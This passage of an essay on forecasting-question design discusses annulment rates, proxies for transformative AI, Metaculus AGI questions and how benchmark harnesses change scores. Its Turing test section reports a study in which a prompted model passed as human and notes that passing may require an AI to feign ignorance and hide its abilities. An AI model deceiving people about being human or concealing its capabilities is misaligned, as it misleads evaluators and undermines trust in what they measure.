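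An experienced forecaster then resolved a random 100 of these by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each, compared with the 15 minutes that Metaculus allows its admins. Three needed to be annulled, one because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection and two because the sources they named didn't publish the required figures.

From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the system's questions need annulment. The estimate is higher than 3% because they started by assuming that every rate was equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one failure and one success to the sample, giving 4 out of 102. They compare this with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that the system's questions are at least as good as those written by people.

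The evidence for "exceeds" is weak. With only 100 questions checked, the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus's 8%. The two sets of questions also differ. The AI system wrote mostly about current policy, diplomacy, markets and court cases, and all its questions were due to resolve within about three months. Metaculus also hosts questions that stay open for years, which leaves more time for sources to disappear or assumptions to fail.

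The AI resolvers also annulled too few questions, only 5 of the 1,499, whereas a rate of 3.9% would imply about 58. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, would have annulled none, partly because they relied on snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. A site that used such agents would have a low annulment rate because it would score people on questions that should have been annulled.

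People disagree about how much a failure rate of a few percent matters. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* compares it to a security that has a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. A commenter replied that traders can allow for the risk, and that bad luck evens out over many markets. That may be true for a trader with thousands of bets, but it doesn't help someone who needs the answer to one question. The post also argues that disputes are far more likely over controversial events, where people most need a source they can trust. If so, an average of 8% understates the risk for a question like the one about Venezuela.

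## Questions about AI capabilities and transformative AI

Nobody can look up whether a machine has become as intelligent as a person, so a question about AI almost always relies on a proxy. It may also have to stay open for years while researchers abandon old tests and invent new ones. Parallel Forecast, a project that built tools for forecasting AI, compiled 76 AI questions for anyone to reuse. In the project's experience, most earlier attempts to write such questions, and many of its own, had failed in a few recurring ways.

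Sometimes an event satisfies a question's wording but not its intention, which Parallel Forecast calls spurious resolution. Suppose a question asks whether any government will nationalize an AI lab before 2024. If the United States took over General Motors to rescue its car factories, the question could resolve Yes because GM also does research on self-driving cars.

Other questions have a trivial pathway, meaning that the answer depends mostly on something unrelated to progress in AI. One example is the question of when an AI will beat people at the video game Angry Birds without built-in knowledge of the game. Few researchers seemed interested in the yearly competition, and results had declined, so a forecaster would mainly be predicting whether anyone with enough money and skill would bother to enter.

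A badly chosen threshold can also ruin a question. AI may be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before it can do 100%, because it could remain unable to do a few odd ones, such as underwater basket weaving, for uninteresting reasons.

Finally, some questions reward people for entering a number they don't believe. Parallel Forecast's example is whether the world will end in 2024. Metaculus has a similar question on whether humans will be extinct five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas. In October 2026, its 168 forecasters put the chance at 1%. Someone who believes the chance is 20% has no reason to enter 20%, because no one would be alive to receive the points if the answer were Yes.

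Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies the governance of AI, proposed a test that catches several of these problems. If E is the important event and Y is the proxy, then a good proxy has

P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1

The proxy should nearly always happen if the important event does, and almost never happen if it doesn't. The Angry Birds question fails the first condition, since AI could become good enough without anyone entering the competition, and the nationalization question fails the second.

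A proxy can mislead readers even if everyone forecasts it well. Suppose E has a 50% chance of happening, the proxy follows in 60% of the cases where E happens, and it occurs in 5% of the cases where E doesn't. The correct forecast for the proxy is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 32.5%

A reader who takes this as the chance of E will be too low by 17.5 percentage points.

### The "weakly general AI" question

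The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when someone would publicly announce an AI system that could pass four tests. About 1,800 people have made forecasts. In the question's original text, the system had to:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person, and specifically one "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
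- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

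The system also had to be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report on its progress in the game. This rules out four specialized programs bundled together, but an admin still has to decide how good the explanation must be.

The Turing test has caused the most trouble. In the 2018 finals of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, four judges each questioned a bot and a person for 25 minutes per round. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver, and no bot ever won it. The organizers dropped the judges in 2019 and then discontinued the contest, so the format was already gone when the Metaculus question based on it opened in January 2020.

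Anthony's question could still be answered after the last Loebner Prize contest because the words "of the type" allowed for other tests. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) asked about the medal itself, two years after that contest. Its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous. For Anthony's question, admins had to decide which other tests were similar enough. They noted that Loebner judges had asked the bots Winograd questions, and concluded that the test must be adversarial and have "reasonably well informed judges".

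That reading matters because an AI has since passed an easier Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then guessed which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without that persona, they picked it 36% of the time.

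GPT-4.5 fooled 73% of judges, which would be more than enough for a silver medal. But the judges were psychology students and paid online recruits, and the median game had only eight messages. Judges made small talk in 61% of games. They did best when they wrote something strange or used standard tricks for derailing a chatbot, but few did. Well-informed judges with 25 minutes would probably have caught GPT-4.5 more often, so the admins have good reason not to count the result.

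Jones and Bergen also found that judges tended to be right when they picked a witness as the human because that witness didn't know something. To pass the Turing test, a machine may therefore have to pretend not to know facts such as the population of Norway. The test partly measures how well a machine hides its abilities, and a very capable AI could fail because its developer never trained it to hide them.

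### Old wording and current rules

The limit on SAT exams passes the clairvoyance test, since a clairvoyant could count the exams in the training data. An admin usually can't, because AI companies seldom publish what they train on. Later versions of the question omit the limit, which made the condition much easier to check but also easier to meet, after people had forecast on the harder version. Admins now mostly avoid such changes.

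The original text also provided for disputes to be settled by a majority vote of the author and two AI experts of his choice, which the current rules wouldn't allow. The question could resolve on a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers, without a demonstration. An AI company would have an obvious interest in making such a statement, and a cautiously worded one could start the kind of argument that followed the 2020 election.

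On October 26, 2026, the question was still unresolved. Metaculus showed a median of September 3, 2027, with the middle half of the forecast between September 23, 2026 and November 1, 2029. A quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some of that may come from old forecasts that nobody updated, but forecasting a past date can also make sense, because the original text sets the answer at the date when the successful system's abilities first became public, even if the ruling comes later. For example, admins could decide in 2027 that a system from the summer of 2026 had qualified.

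The forecast has moved later as well as earlier as AI has improved. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reports that it was 2050 in early 2020 and January 2026 by mid-2023. In October 2025 it was October 17, 2027, and over the next year it moved only about six weeks earlier. Part of the reason it hasn't moved earlier more steadily is that every month without a resolution rules out an early date. Still, the median for a stricter question about general AI moved from June 2033 to November 2030 over the same year, so forecasters evidently thought AI was advancing quickly. They may have doubted that anyone would soon hold the right kind of Turing test, which would be a trivial pathway in Parallel Forecast's sense.

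A question with several required tests is especially vulnerable to this. Suppose the chances that an AI will pass before some deadline are 90% for the Atari game, 95% each for the SAT and the Winograd challenge, and 60% for the Turing test. If these are independent, the chance that it passes all four is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 49%

If an AI were certain to pass the three easier tests, the combined chance would rise only to 60%. Raising the chance of passing the Turing test alone to 90% would bring it to 73%. The tests are probably not independent, because an AI that passes one is more likely to pass the others, but the combined chance can't exceed the 60% chance of passing the Turing test. These numbers are invented, though 60% was also the community prediction on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which had closed and was awaiting resolution in December 2024.

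### Model cars and world GDP

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written many Metaculus questions about AI, set a higher bar in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The AI must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are told to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent. It must average at least 90% on a standard set of exam questions from many academic fields, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve at least 90% of the problems in the APPS programming benchmark on the first attempt.

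This version specifies the judges' task, which Anthony's question left to a defunct contest, and it tests whether an AI can act in the physical world. But an AI that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't assemble a toy car. The two written tests are also getting old. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists nine benchmarks for which OpenAI published graphs when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither of Barnett's is among them. So an AI might well pass both without anyone reporting the scores.

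Other questions define AI by its effects. The Metaculus user nostramus considers this more concrete than comparing a machine with a human mind, and cites the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has proposed a definition of "transformative AI". A common economic definition counts AI as transformative once world GDP in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak, which is far above the typical growth of about 3% a year.

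A recent wager shows how much detail such a definition needs. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier.

The comparison with the peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 88 and then reached 103 a year later, it would have grown by 17% that year but be only 3% above its peak. The terms specify the official data series and count only humans as people, even if statisticians someday include AI systems in the population. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the government's third estimate. They haven't yet chosen an arbiter for disputes, whereas Metaculus would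 name a Resolution Council in advance. Despite the title, the terms don't require AI to cause the growth, but this is probably harmless because it is hard to think of anything else that would.

By Dafoe's test, GDP is therefore good at avoiding false alarms but much worse at catching every case that matters. An AI could cause a catastrophe before it raised GDP at all. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, from a group of experienced forecasters, argues that economic effects will probably lag behind the most advanced capabilities, which may be the most dangerous ones.

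Metaculus forecasters expect world GDP to be growing by only about 7% a year five years after AGI, even without a catastrophe. That is roughly half of what the 115% definition requires, though the median comes from only 35 people. Forecast dates also seem to depend heavily on the definition. In July 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was June 2037, while the median for world GDP exceeding 130% of its previous peak was October 2050. Different people may have answered the two questions, so the definitions may not explain all of the 13-year gap.

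### The same model with two scores

A benchmark produces a number, but that number depends partly on how someone runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. An AI model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game and passes on its moves.

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November, according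 to an ARC Prize post that Mowshowitz quotes.

A hypothetical question on whether any AI will score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027 could resolve differently depending on which setup counts. GPT-6.2 Astra had already reached that score in November with the adapter, but was almost 15 points short with the standard harness. Both scores are correct. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that AI agents do best when they remember what they have done, and a human player would be allowed to remember. But a common harness makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

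The question writer has to choose a harness and probably an effort level. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at its medium setting and 62.7% at its highest. The question writer should also name the leaderboard. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose winning programs can all run offline, scored 72.56%.

### Remedies and their costs

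An "or equivalent" clause is the simplest way to protect a question against a test that disappears. Barnett's question already needs one, since its link to the model car's assembly guide leads to an archived copy. If the manufacturer stops selling the kit, the clause allows a similar one. But an admin must then decide what is similar. A snap-together plastic car might have as many parts as the Ferrari and be far easier for a robot to assemble, and forecasters would have to guess whether it counts.

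These clauses don't help if nobody runs a similar test. Parallel Forecast's solution was the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical knowledge of AI who could rule on what a system would be able to do. Suppose that in 2000 someone had predicted that by 2020 an AI could teach itself to play Othello better than any human. By 2020 the methods very probably existed, but nobody had built the program. A council could resolve the question Yes if it was more than 95% confident that an attempt to build it would succeed.

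Parallel Forecast used the same idea in a question on whether an AI would score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. The question could resolve Yes if experts thought it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a system. This removes the trivial pathway, but forecasters then have to predict the experts' confidence. If the experts are 90% sure, the answer is No, even though a lab could probably build the system. The question also resolves without an experiment that could show the experts were wrong. A council must also still exist when its question resolves, and Anthony's question isn't scheduled to close until 2200.

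Another option is to split a question into a group of narrower ones. Forecasters could give separate dates for the Turing test, the Winograd challenge, the SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and readers could see which test was expected to take longest. But four different systems could then pass the four tests, so the group would lose the "unified" requirement that made the original question about general ability. Narrow questions may also attract fewer forecasters. Only four people made forecasts on Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), about the original ARC benchmark, compared with about 1,800 on Anthony's question. Their median was July 2026, but the question resolved as December 20, 2024, five months after it opened.

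A conditional tree keeps the questions separate but shows how forecasters think they are connected. Forecasters answer each question once for every combination of answers to the earlier ones. For example, they could estimate the chance that world GDP will exceed 115% of its previous peak before 2036, first assuming that an AI passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test before 2029 and then assuming that none does. Forecasts of 30% and 28% would suggest that the Turing test is a poor guide to economic change, while forecasts of 60% and 5% would make it a useful indicator.

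The number of forecasts grows quickly as questions are added to a tree. A full tree of four yes-or-no questions requires 15 forecasts, but only four would have their conditions met, and Metaculus would annul the other 11. AI forecasters could fill in the branches cheaply, but Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among their remaining challenges.
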